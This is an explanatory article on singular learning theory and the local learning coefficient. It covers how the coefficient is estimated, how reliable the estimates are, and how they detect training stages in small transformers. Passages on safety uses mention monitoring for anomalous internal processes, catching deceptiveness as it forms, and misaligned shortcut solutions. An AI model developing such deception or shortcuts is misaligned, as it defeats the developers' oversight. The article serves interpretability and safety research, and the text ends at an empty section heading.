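# Singular learning theory in AI safety practice: what its tools have been used for

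## What is singular learning theory, and what was it meant to do for AI safety?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of learning in statistical models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, belong to this class. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory with students and collaborators for more than two decades, and since 2023 a group of AI safety researchers has been turning it into tools for studying how networks change as they train. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that measures how complex a network's solution is by how much room the parameters have to move before the predictions get worse.

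### The loss landscape

A neural network turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters determine what it computes, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the network predicts, averaged over examples. The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each possible parameter setting is the loss for that setting. With two parameters, one could draw it as hills and valleys over a map. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts at a random point on this surface and takes many small steps downhill, each computed from a small batch of examples.

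Classical statistics assumes that the bottom of the landscape looks like a bowl. A straight line fitted to some points, for example, has a slope and an intercept, and changing either gives a different line, so exactly one setting fits best. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two conditions behind this picture. No two parameter settings may give the same distribution of outputs, and every small change of the parameters must change that distribution measurably (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). Statisticians call a model that meets both conditions regular, and any other model singular. Many textbook results depend on regularity. In a regular model, the plausible settings concentrate around the best one in a bell curve as data accumulate, and the penalty for complexity depends only on the number of parameters.

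Neural networks break both conditions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the transformer, the architecture of most language models. In each attention head, which carries information from one word to another, two matrices act one after the other, and only their product affects the output. So doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the network's output unchanged.

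This freedom to change parameters without raising the loss is called degeneracy. University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to podcast host Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that degeneracy varies across the loss landscape, so it can't simply be divided out. Solutions that model the data in different ways have different amounts of degeneracy around them, so measuring it can help tell what kind of solution a model has found.

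### The local learning coefficient

To measure it, take a network at the bottom of a valley and choose a small tolerance ε. Collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum, and call their total volume V(ε). A stricter tolerance leaves less volume. Watanabe proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the volume shrinks like a power of the tolerance:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole landscape, and Lau and colleagues defined a local version for the neighbourhood of one solution.

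Two losses with a single parameter w show how the exponent behaves. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley floor is flatter, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the w² interval by nine tenths, from 0.2 to 0.02, and the w⁴ interval by about two thirds, from about 0.63 to 0.2.

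A model with two parameters, u and v, and loss (u+v)² also has an LLC of 1/2. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length does not depend on ε, so its area shrinks like ε^(1/2). If the loss were u²+v², the region would be a disc of area πε, and the LLC would be 1. Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, while directions in which the loss stays constant add nothing. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares, which has an LLC of 4. This is why researchers often interpret twice the LLC as an effective number of parameters.

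Counting the flat directions is easier and sometimes works, but it fails for a loss like u²v², which is zero along both axes, so the best settings form a cross. At the centre of the cross the surface has no curvature in any direction, so a count of curved directions would give the model zero effective parameters, although the loss depends on both u and v. Measuring the volume instead gives an LLC of 1/2, because the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2) times a factor of log(1/ε). (The log factor is the reason for the phrase "up to logarithms".) Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as roughly the number of additional bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents the LLC in these terms, with a low value for solutions that have many almost equally good solutions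 around them.

The LLC measures "complexity" in a narrow sense. Partly in reply to the critic Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model that blends two functions, an identity function with weight w⁸ and a random lookup table with weight 1 − w⁸. Near w = 0 the model reproduces the lookup table, and the LLC is only 1/16 because w⁸ stays tiny there and moving w barely changes the output. Near w = 1 it reproduces the identity function, and the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table therefore has the lower LLC, even though anyone would call the identity function simpler. A low LLC means that this particular architecture has many ways of expressing a solution. It doesn't guarantee that a person would find the solution simple or that the solution is safe.

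The definition also raises a problem of scale, because it concerns an exact minimum and a tolerance that shrinks to zero, while researchers study networks that stopped training before reaching a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the difference with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.0001, the w⁴ term dominates and the exponent is close to 1/4. The w² term dominates only when the tolerance falls far below one in a hundred million, and the exponent then approaches 1/2, the value given by the definition. Nobody can compute the volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameter settings around the trained one.

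### Accuracy against complexity

The LLC matters because it appears in a formula for which solutions learning will favour. The formula belongs to Bayesian statistics, where one keeps a probability for every parameter setting and revises all of them as examples arrive. The revised probabilities form the posterior. A region of the landscape can earn a large share of the posterior through low loss, or through containing a great many settings that are nearly as good as its best one. The free energy of a region, a term from physics, is minus the logarithm of its weight in the posterior, so low free energy means high probability. For n examples, Watanabe's result is

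F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

where L is the loss at the best point of the region and λ its learning coefficient. One can see roughly where the second term comes from. After n examples, settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum are hard to tell apart from the best. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In a regular model λ is half the number of parameters, and the formula turns into the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

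Suppose a loss landscape has two solutions, a simple one with a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 10, and a more accurate one with a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 50.

| Examples (n) | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, accurate solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 92 = 1,192 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 | simple |
| 100,000 | 11,000 + 115 = 11,115 | 10,000 + 576 = 10,576 | accurate |

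The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the posterior favours the more accurate solution. The switch comes when n divided by log n exceeds the gap in LLC divided by the gap in loss, here 40/0.01 = 4,000, which happens at about 42,600 examples. The change is abrupt. Leaving out the formula's smaller terms, the odds are more than 8,000 to one in favour of the simple solution a thousand examples before that point, and about as high in favour of the accurate one a thousand examples after it. Researchers in the field call such a jump a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water. In a regular model the posterior just narrows around one point, without any such jump.

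SLT also relates the LLC, λ, to performance on new data. In the Bayesian setting, after training on n examples, the expected error on new examples exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n. The classical formula uses half the parameter count instead of λ, so it predicts severe overfitting for a network with a billion parameters. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents degeneracy as the explanation for why large networks generalise so well.

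All of this describes an idealised Bayesian learner. A real training run has no posterior and just updates a single set of parameters to reduce the loss. Murfet acknowledged to Filan that no theorem shows the predictions carry over to real training; researchers guess that the same landscape shapes both processes, and test that guess by experiment. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites some support for it, an experiment on transformers trained to solve regression problems. SGD first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC and only later settled on a memorised one with a higher LLC. This is the order one would expect from the free energy formula, though the experiment used a small system built for the purpose.

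### From Watanabe to Timaeus

SLT had a tiny following when Murfet and his Melbourne colleague Susan Wei took it up. In *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction for AI researchers from June 2023, Liam Carroll lamented how little attention machine learning researchers had paid to it. That same month, SLT specialists met researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems try to do what people want. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, announced the event for 19 June to 1 July, with a week of tutorials live-streamed from the Topos Institute and a week of research talks.

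The research agenda that came out of the summit is called developmental interpretability. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described its aim as tools for detecting, locating, interpreting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. The full statement, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), followed on 12 July. Mechanistic interpretability, the established approach, tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's circuits, the sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The new agenda proposed following the network through training, much as embryologists learn about an animal by studying how it develops. The researchers were betting that enough of a network's structure appears in phase transitions to organise the whole study around them, and that most of the jumps reported in training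 were phase transitions in Watanabe's sense.

They also listed ways the bet could fail. Transitions might be too rare to account for much of what a network learns, or too frequent to sort. Each transition might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with the original problem every time. Or the structures might form separately, and understanding each one might not explain the finished model. Their plan began with six months of sanity checks.

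Readers disagreed about whether phase transitions should be central to the agenda. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought they deserved more emphasis. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, which gives observers time to see where its behaviour is heading, so safety work has to catch the sudden changes. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, admired the agenda but would have put generalisation at the centre, with or without phase transitions. She also said the theory had two main gaps, the missing link between Bayesian inference and SGD and the lack of an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models.

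In October 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched a research organisation, Timaeus, to pursue the agenda, which they credited to Murfet. It started with a $142,000 grant and has since merged into another organisation, Resolution. In the announcement, the founders gave what they considered the strongest criticism of their programme, that nobody knew how common phase transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment. A commenter pointed out that an S-shaped drop in the loss can arise from ordinary training dynamics. Someone on the project conceded in reply that researchers had not yet established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy networks.

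### What the tools were to do

The most immediate goal was to find stages of training. If the LLC shifts when a network moves from one kind of solution to another, then measuring it at a series of checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) should reveal turning points that don't show in the loss curve. Murfet attributes this to a large network learning many things at once. While one circuit is on a plateau, the network may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. Hoogland and colleagues also wanted to trace each change to a subset of the parameters, so that people using slower interpretability methods would know when and where to look. By February 2024 Timaeus was calling these changes developmental stages instead of phase transitions, because the ones it had found in small transformers were not always quick when measured in training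 steps.

A more direct proposed safety use was mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging when a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, the October 2023 post that presented LLC estimation to the alignment community, named this as a potential application and predicted that the techniques would become "a fixture in the alignment toolkit". Four months later, Timaeus was more guarded about the timing. It expected anomaly detection to come eventually from "structural generalisation", a new line of theory about which internal structures are responsible when a model's predictions shift with its inputs, and said this would need non-trivial progress in SLT.

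Singular learning theory was also meant to improve evaluations. Developers usually test a model by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. Hoogland and colleagues objected that it is well known in program verification, where engineers try to prove software correct, that such checks cannot in general assure that a system does what its makers think. Timaeus therefore set out to create "understanding-based evals", tests informed by what is happening inside the model. In the best case, developers would notice a dangerous capability (the 2023 agenda's example was deceptiveness) as it began to form, and would intervene or stop the training run.

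Of the hopes for SLT, predicting generalisation was the most closely tied to the existing mathematics, but it was also where that mathematics fell furthest short. The λ/n result applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. Safety researchers worry about models that behave identically in training but differently in situations unlike it, and SLT had no ready formula for that case.

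The idea of using the theory to choose training data came to the fore last. By 2025 it had moved to the centre.

### From watching training to shaping it

In February 2025 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued that most alignment techniques work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers fine-tune on examples of good behaviour, on human preferences between answers, or against a written set of principles. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations, but developers control only the data and understand little about these later steps.

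The free energy formula gave them a specific reason to worry. Suppose the simple solution in the example above is a misaligned shortcut and the accurate one is the behaviour the developers intended. A Bayesian learner with too few examples will settle on the shortcut, even if the intended behaviour is the best possible fit to the training data. The argument assumes that the aligned solution has the higher LLC. The authors think this is plausible because human values are full of exceptions and edge cases, but they don't measure it, and they call the result a proof of concept.

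Their programme had two halves, "learning to read" and "learning to write". Reading is interpretability, which now had to connect a model's structure to how it generalises. Writing, which they named patterning, means working out which patterns to put into the data to get a desired structure. That July, Hoogland (2025) restated the case in *SLT for AI Safety* as a chain in which structure in the data determines the geometry of the loss landscape, which determines the course of development, which determines the algorithms in the final network. If researchers could even partly reverse this chain, they could work out what data to train on to get the algorithm they wanted. Between 2023 and 2025, the intended use of the tools had shifted from monitoring training runs, and stopping them if necessary, to choosing the training data.

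Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered the objection that machine learning has done well enough by trial and error, without such a theory. They replied that tinkerers improved the steam engine for decades, until higher pressures caused fatal explosions and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The analogy shows that theory can become necessary, but not that SLT is the right theory. They also considered the objection that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach. They agreed that this was quite plausible, but thought it was still worth trying. *SLT for AI Safety* adds that success would not guarantee safety by itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, makes the task even harder because the model helps produce the data it learns from.

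## How is the local learning coefficient estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Researchers estimate the LLC by randomly changing a trained network's parameters many times and recording how much the loss rises on average. If the loss stays low across a large region around the trained parameters, most changes raise it only slightly, and the estimate is low. Lau and colleagues developed a way to do this with little enough compute for large networks, and most of the applied work on SLT depends on their method.

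### From random draws to a number

The disturbances can't be arbitrary, because almost any large random change would ruin a network. The procedure therefore draws parameter settings from a localised posterior, a probability distribution that favours low loss and stays near the trained network:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

Here w* is the trained setting, w is a nearby one, and L is the average loss over n examples. The first term makes settings with high loss unlikely, and the second makes settings far from w* unlikely. The factor β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics, and it matters only through the product nβ. When β is high (a low temperature), the draws stay close to the valley floor, and when it is low they spread up its sides.

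The estimate takes four steps:

1. Start at w* and record its loss.
2. Move the parameters slightly downhill, using the gradient from a small batch of examples, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
3. Repeat the second step hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss each time, and throw away the early records, from before the loss levelled off.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average of the remaining losses, and multiply by nβ.

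As a formula, the estimate is nβ · (average L(w) − L(w*)). The second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. In symbols, each step changes w by

(η/2) · [ −nβ · ∇L(w) + γ · (w* − w) ] + √η · z

where η is the step size, ∇L the gradient on the batch and z fresh Gaussian noise. Older samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. An SGLD step costs about as much as an ordinary training step.

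Multiplying the mean loss rise by nβ recovers the exponent λ. If the volume with a loss rise below ε grows like ε^λ, then the density of volume at ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior weights this density by exp(−nβ · ε), so the loss rise follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ).

We can check this on the earlier examples, w² and w⁴, whose LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. With nβ set to 100 and no pull towards w*, the draws for w² follow a normal distribution with variance 1/200, so the loss averages 0.005, and multiplying by 100 gives 0.5. For w⁴, the loss averages 0.0025, which gives 0.25.

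### What the settings do

The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is β = 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples. As *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, a theorem of Watanabe's implies that an ideal sampler at this temperature gives an unbiased estimate as n grows. For a million training examples, nβ would be about 72,000. The values used in practice can be much lower. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), the software library that Timaeus publishes for these measurements, sets nβ to 30 in its introductory example, the value the formula gives for about 150 training examples.

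The localisation strength γ keeps the draws near w*. If it is too weak, they may drift off to another solution, and if it is too strong, they reflect the pull and hardly register the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact effect for a bowl-shaped loss. A direction with curvature μ, where the loss rises as (μ/2)w², adds

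½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. For the loss w², μ is 2. With nβ at 100, a γ of 1 gives 0.4975, close to the right answer, and a γ of 200 gives only 0.25. The same formula shows that the estimate depends on steepness, which the LLC itself ignores. The much shallower loss 0.005w² also has an LLC of 1/2, but with nβ at 100 and γ at 1 its estimate is 0.25. At any finite temperature, then, the estimator counts steep directions almost fully and shallow ones in part.

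In the experience of Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. In the w² example, with nβ at 100, no localisation and exact gradients, a step size of 0.0001 gives a long-run estimate of 0.5025, close to the true value of 0.5. Raising the step size to 0.001 gives 0.526, and 0.01 gives 1.0. At 0.02 the draws never settle. Small steps require a longer chain, because the draws start at the minimum and need time to spread out. With a step size of 0.0001, the expected rise in loss after 20 steps is only a third of its long-run value, so a chain that stops early gives too low an estimate.

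Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the recorded loss is flat. As a check on step size, they also calculate how often a more exact sampler would accept the chain's steps rather than reject them because of numerical error. They aim for an acceptance rate of 90 to 95 per cent; a lower rate means the steps are too large.

Researchers usually run several chains from the same starting point. The example for Timaeus' *devinterp* package runs four, with 200 draws each. The spread between chains shows how noisy an estimate is, but it can't reveal an error that all the chains share. The package's developers warn that all sampling is sensitive to the sampler's settings, and they include a tool that repeats the estimate over a range of step sizes and inverse temperatures.

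### Tests against known answers

The true LLC is hard to calculate, so the estimator can be tested against it on few kinds of model. The main one is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but many settings of its parameters compute the same function, and Miki Aoyagi has derived its learning coefficient exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the theoretical values over the whole range. This held even when they first trained the network with SGD and started the sampler where training ended, as in practice.

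On a small nonlinear network, SGLD also agreed with the more exact sampler for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using small batches caused little error there.

The evidence from linear networks has two weaknesses. First, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among the perfect solutions, and the solution under test may have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, therefore describe the earlier comparison as one against a lower bound. Second, Lau and colleagues' advice on settings came largely from experience with these networks, so there is less reason to trust it for other networks.

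Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried the estimator on other small models. One was a product of two matrices with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a limited rank r, the number of independent directions the product can use. Theory gives an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². The curve he fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r² plus a constant, which has the right shape but coefficients about 13 per cent too small.

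His other test with a known answer used polynomials of degree up to 1,000. These are regular models, so the LLC should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower than that, and lower still when he drew the inputs from a narrower interval. A likely cause is that the estimator only partly counts shallow directions. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the hundredth power never exceeds 10⁻³⁰, so its coefficient can change enormously with almost no effect on the loss, and the estimator barely counts it. At the highest degrees, his 500 examples were also too few to determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that the models become singular because different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

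### Larger networks

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient of a large language model, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked to compression for an independent check on the estimates. If a model's parameters can vary a lot with little effect on its loss, storing them less precisely should not hurt performance much. They proved a version of this for an idealised code, whose length beyond the unavoidable minimum grows as λ log n. They then measured how far models from Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, could be compressed before their loss rose by a fixed amount.

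Among models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, which rounds each parameter to fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates put checkpoints in a sensible order. It provides little evidence about their absolute size, because the relation would still be linear if every estimate were wrong by the same factor.

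Mathematical results may make it possible to check estimates on more networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds for a wider class of small networks, and an estimate above its bound must be wrong. These networks are still much simpler than transformers.

### Bias in the sampler

The first reason to doubt the estimates is the sampler's step size. In the w² example, any fixed step size pushed the estimate above 0.5, even though the gradients were exact. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that SGLD's leading error is proportional to the step size and that part of it remains however large the batches are. It is unclear how much this error distorts an LLC estimate, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry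 of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the question as an open problem.

Mathematicians have proved that SGLD converges to the right distribution if its steps shrink as the chain runs, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the proofs make assumptions that fail for deep linear networks and probably for degenerate landscapes in general. The proofs typically require that the gradient grow no faster than in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The loss w⁴ violates this requirement because its gradient is 4w³. With nβ at 100 and a step size of 0.001, the gradient part of an SGLD step multiplies w by 1 − 0.2w². This moves w from 1 to 0.8, closer to the minimum at 0, but it moves w from 4 to −8.8, and then to about 127 on the next step.

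A chain that starts at the bottom will almost never get that far out, because nearly all draws for this loss lie within 0.5 of zero. That may be roughly why local sampling works when global guarantees fail, but nobody has proved it for neural networks. Lau and colleagues also conjecture that replacing a hard boundary with a soft pull towards w* gives the true LLC under suitable conditions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark to test LLC estimates empirically. They used newer mathematical results to generate deep linear networks, some more degenerate than others, whose exact LLC at the chosen solution was known, and ran five samplers on them. Every sampler gave the right average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average was right. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that adapt each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients,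 were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking solutions correctly by LLC, which Hitchcock and Hoogland consider more important than absolute values in many applications.

The paper favors RMSPropSGLD over plain SGLD because its failures are obvious. When the steps were too large on the attention heads of a small language model, RMSPropSGLD returned error values, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

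The benchmark also showed that the bias depends on degeneracy, which is what the estimator is supposed to measure. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers were too high at the less degenerate solutions. Both errors tend to exaggerate the difference between a simple and a complex solution, so the estimates may still rank the two correctly.

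*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies samplers with small steps on connected sets of equally good solutions, and finds that noise pulls the samplers towards the more singular parts of the set. An estimate meant for one solution could therefore describe a more degenerate one nearby.

### Networks that have not reached a minimum

The formula subtracts the loss at w* and assumes that w* is the lowest point nearby, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose training on the loss w² stopped at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.01. With nβ at 100 and weak localisation, the draws settle around the true minimum and their loss averages 0.005. The estimate is then 100 × (0.005 − 0.01) = −0.5, although the true LLC can't be negative.

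Estimates are sometimes negative. Lau and colleagues found a few negative values in experiments on an image classifier and removed them by hand. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a stable estimate of 147 ± 2 for a whole block of a small network, but the estimate for a single inactive unit in that block was negative, and no choice of settings fixed it.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, builds on an alternative by Toru Imai that needs no baseline. In the gamma distribution above, the variance of the loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. With small batches, the measured loss also varies with the choice of examples. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same parameters on several batches, and subtracted it. In one set of small image classifiers, the noise made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance midway through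 training. The raw measure fell over the later part of all five training runs, while the corrected one reached a low point in mid-training and rose again. Cai's method doesn't remove the effect of a slope, which makes this measure too high instead of too low.

Researchers have defended using LLC estimates for networks that are not at a minimum. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) cites the tests on trained linear networks as evidence that the estimator recovers the coefficient of a nearby minimum. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. It breaks the patterns in a body of text into components of different strengths and shows that LLC estimates are insensitive to components below a threshold. A network may have fully learned the strong patterns while it is still improving on the weak ones. The estimate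 then describes the geometry for a simplified version of the data, for which the network is close enough to a minimum. On this account, the inverse temperature acts as a "resolution dial" that sets the threshold.

### Does a good estimate confirm the theory?

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that even if the sampler worked perfectly, the results would not confirm SLT. He accepts that Watanabe's formulas hold for any fixed network given enough data. But the formulas assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow without limit. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formulas might need an exponentially large dataset.

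His other general objection is that exact singularities are fragile. Almost any small imperfection in how a network fits its task makes a degenerate minimum quadratic at a tiny scale, and with unlimited data that quadratic shape determines the learning coefficient. For the earlier example c²w² + w⁴, with c = 0.01 and nβ = 100, the estimate is about 1/4, while the definition gives 1/2, though 1/4 is arguably more useful.

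Vaintrob admits that worst cases of this kind often don't matter in practice, so he gives two examples where he thinks SLT does fail. The first is a network that learns modular addition. Physicists' mean-field theory, which treats the neurons as random samples from a common distribution, predicts the network's behaviour well. In that account, no single valley determines the free energy, and the coefficient that plays the role of the LLC isn't rational, although SLT requires it to be.

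His second example, which he calls "particularly damning", is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives a clean answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks they tend to decrease gradually instead, and Vaintrob finds that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. He omits much of the mathematics for this example and concedes that matrix approximation may be a poor model of learning in general.

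Vaintrob admires the experiments by Timaeus and others, and wants to describe them in thermodynamic terms. The LLC estimate is then a heat capacity, which measures how the average loss responds to temperature, and it can be informative whether or not a singularity explains it. Lau and colleagues also note that the learning coefficient can be viewed as a heat capacity, so the disagreement is about what explains the measurements. The resolution-dial account partly answers the objection by treating the estimate as a property of simplified data at a chosen temperature, but it doesn't show that singularities explain how high-dimensional networks behave at that temperature.

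If Vaintrob is right, researchers can still use the measurements but can't assume that Watanabe's theorems apply to them. For example, they can't put an estimate into the λ/n formula and expect the right error on new data. Lakkapragada also tried to make predictions from the estimates, combining free energy with a chemical law about reaction rates to predict how long a network takes to move from one solution to another. Among 500 small networks trained on modular arithmetic, 168 went from memorising to generalising, and their timing followed the predicted trend only weakly. In a second toy model, the direction of the trend depended on how he identified the transitions. He added the chemical law to SLT himself, so its failure wouldn't refute SLT.

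### Using relative values

For networks whose true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context. In their image-classifier experiments, they chose one group of sampler settings for each series and used it at every checkpoint of every run in that series. Such estimates can show that a network changed between two checkpoints, or that one training method led to a simpler solution than another, but they can't establish how many effective parameters a network has. A developer also couldn't set a fixed LLC value as an alarm threshold for all models, because the estimate would shift with the temperature, step size and architecture.

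Even a relative change is convincing only if the bias stays about the same across the comparison, and a network early in training differs from a finished one in slope, noise and degeneracy, all of which affect the bias. One remedy is to repeat the measurement with other settings. Cai did so at four localisation strengths for each of the five training runs, and the dip and recovery appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations. It also helps to check how far the sampler's draws have moved from the trained parameters. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved the parameters far enough to change the model's predictions, so a turning point in a curve of estimates may reflect the landscape some distance from the trained network.

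## Can it find stages of training that the loss curve hides?

A turning point in an LLC curve is useful only if something in the network changes there. The main test of this is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and four colleagues, including Murfet, first posted in February 2024 and revised in August 2025. They estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, divided training at the turning points, and looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure. Eight of the ten stages they found coincided at least roughly with a change they could identify.

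### Ten stages in two models

The first model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It has 3.4 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, and it trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The team chose this design because Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already worked out much of how such models develop.

The second model has 51,717 parameters and solves artificial regression problems. Each input is a series of up to eight (x, y) pairs, where x is a list of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights change from one series to the next, so the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs. This is a form of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from its input without changing its parameters.

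The team fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and drew a stage boundary wherever the curve's slope was zero or nearly zero. A boundary can be a peak, a trough or a pause in a longer rise. The idea comes from the pauses between Bayesian phase transitions. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how small a slope counts as zero. Once the team had fixed these, a program could find the boundaries without further judgement.

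| Model | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and starts using word order |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms the first part of the induction circuit |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Completes the induction circuit |
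| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Unexplained |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both changes continue, and the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
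| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Unexplained |

In its first stage, the language model learned bigram frequencies, or how often one token follows another. By the end of that stage, its predictions were within 0.3 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible match to those frequencies. In the second stage, it became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. This requires information about word order, and removing the model's information about position also began to hurt its predictions in this stage.

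The induction circuit, which formed next, continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" has appeared once and the model then reaches the token "D", the circuit makes "urs" more likely. It relies on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token, and these began to emerge in the third stage. Second-layer heads use the first-layer heads' output to find the earlier "D" and predict whatever followed it. The second-layer heads formed in the fourth stage, when the model also began to learn in context.

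During the regression model's third and fourth stages, its loss on typical inputs improved slightly, but it became worse at in-context learning when the x values were unusually large. Meanwhile, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the model's internal signals before the output, went to zero. When such a weight is zero, the parameters that take that signal as input can change more freely without affecting the output, so the landscape becomes more degenerate. The team conjectures that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, but did not establish a causal link.

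The language model's first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random seed, and its last stage split into two further stages in three of those runs. The regression model went through the same five stages in all five runs. However, its estimated LLC rose by 3.56 in the last stage, which is less than the typical spread of 4.2 between repeated estimates.

The stages match known changes less closely than the table suggests, and the researchers call their evidence suggestive. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together near the start of the second stage, thousands of steps before the boundary that precedes the circuit's visible formation. A one-layer version of the language model switched from bigrams to longer sequences at step 900, just as the two-layer model did, but step 900 was the second boundary in its LLC curve, and the researchers did not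 investigate the extra boundary closely. They also searched for changes after finding the boundaries, and with enough things to measure, one can find a change in almost any stretch of training.

The regression model's first two stage boundaries are clearly visible in its loss curve, but its last two are not. The language model's boundaries are also hard to see in the loss.

### A general solution that does not last

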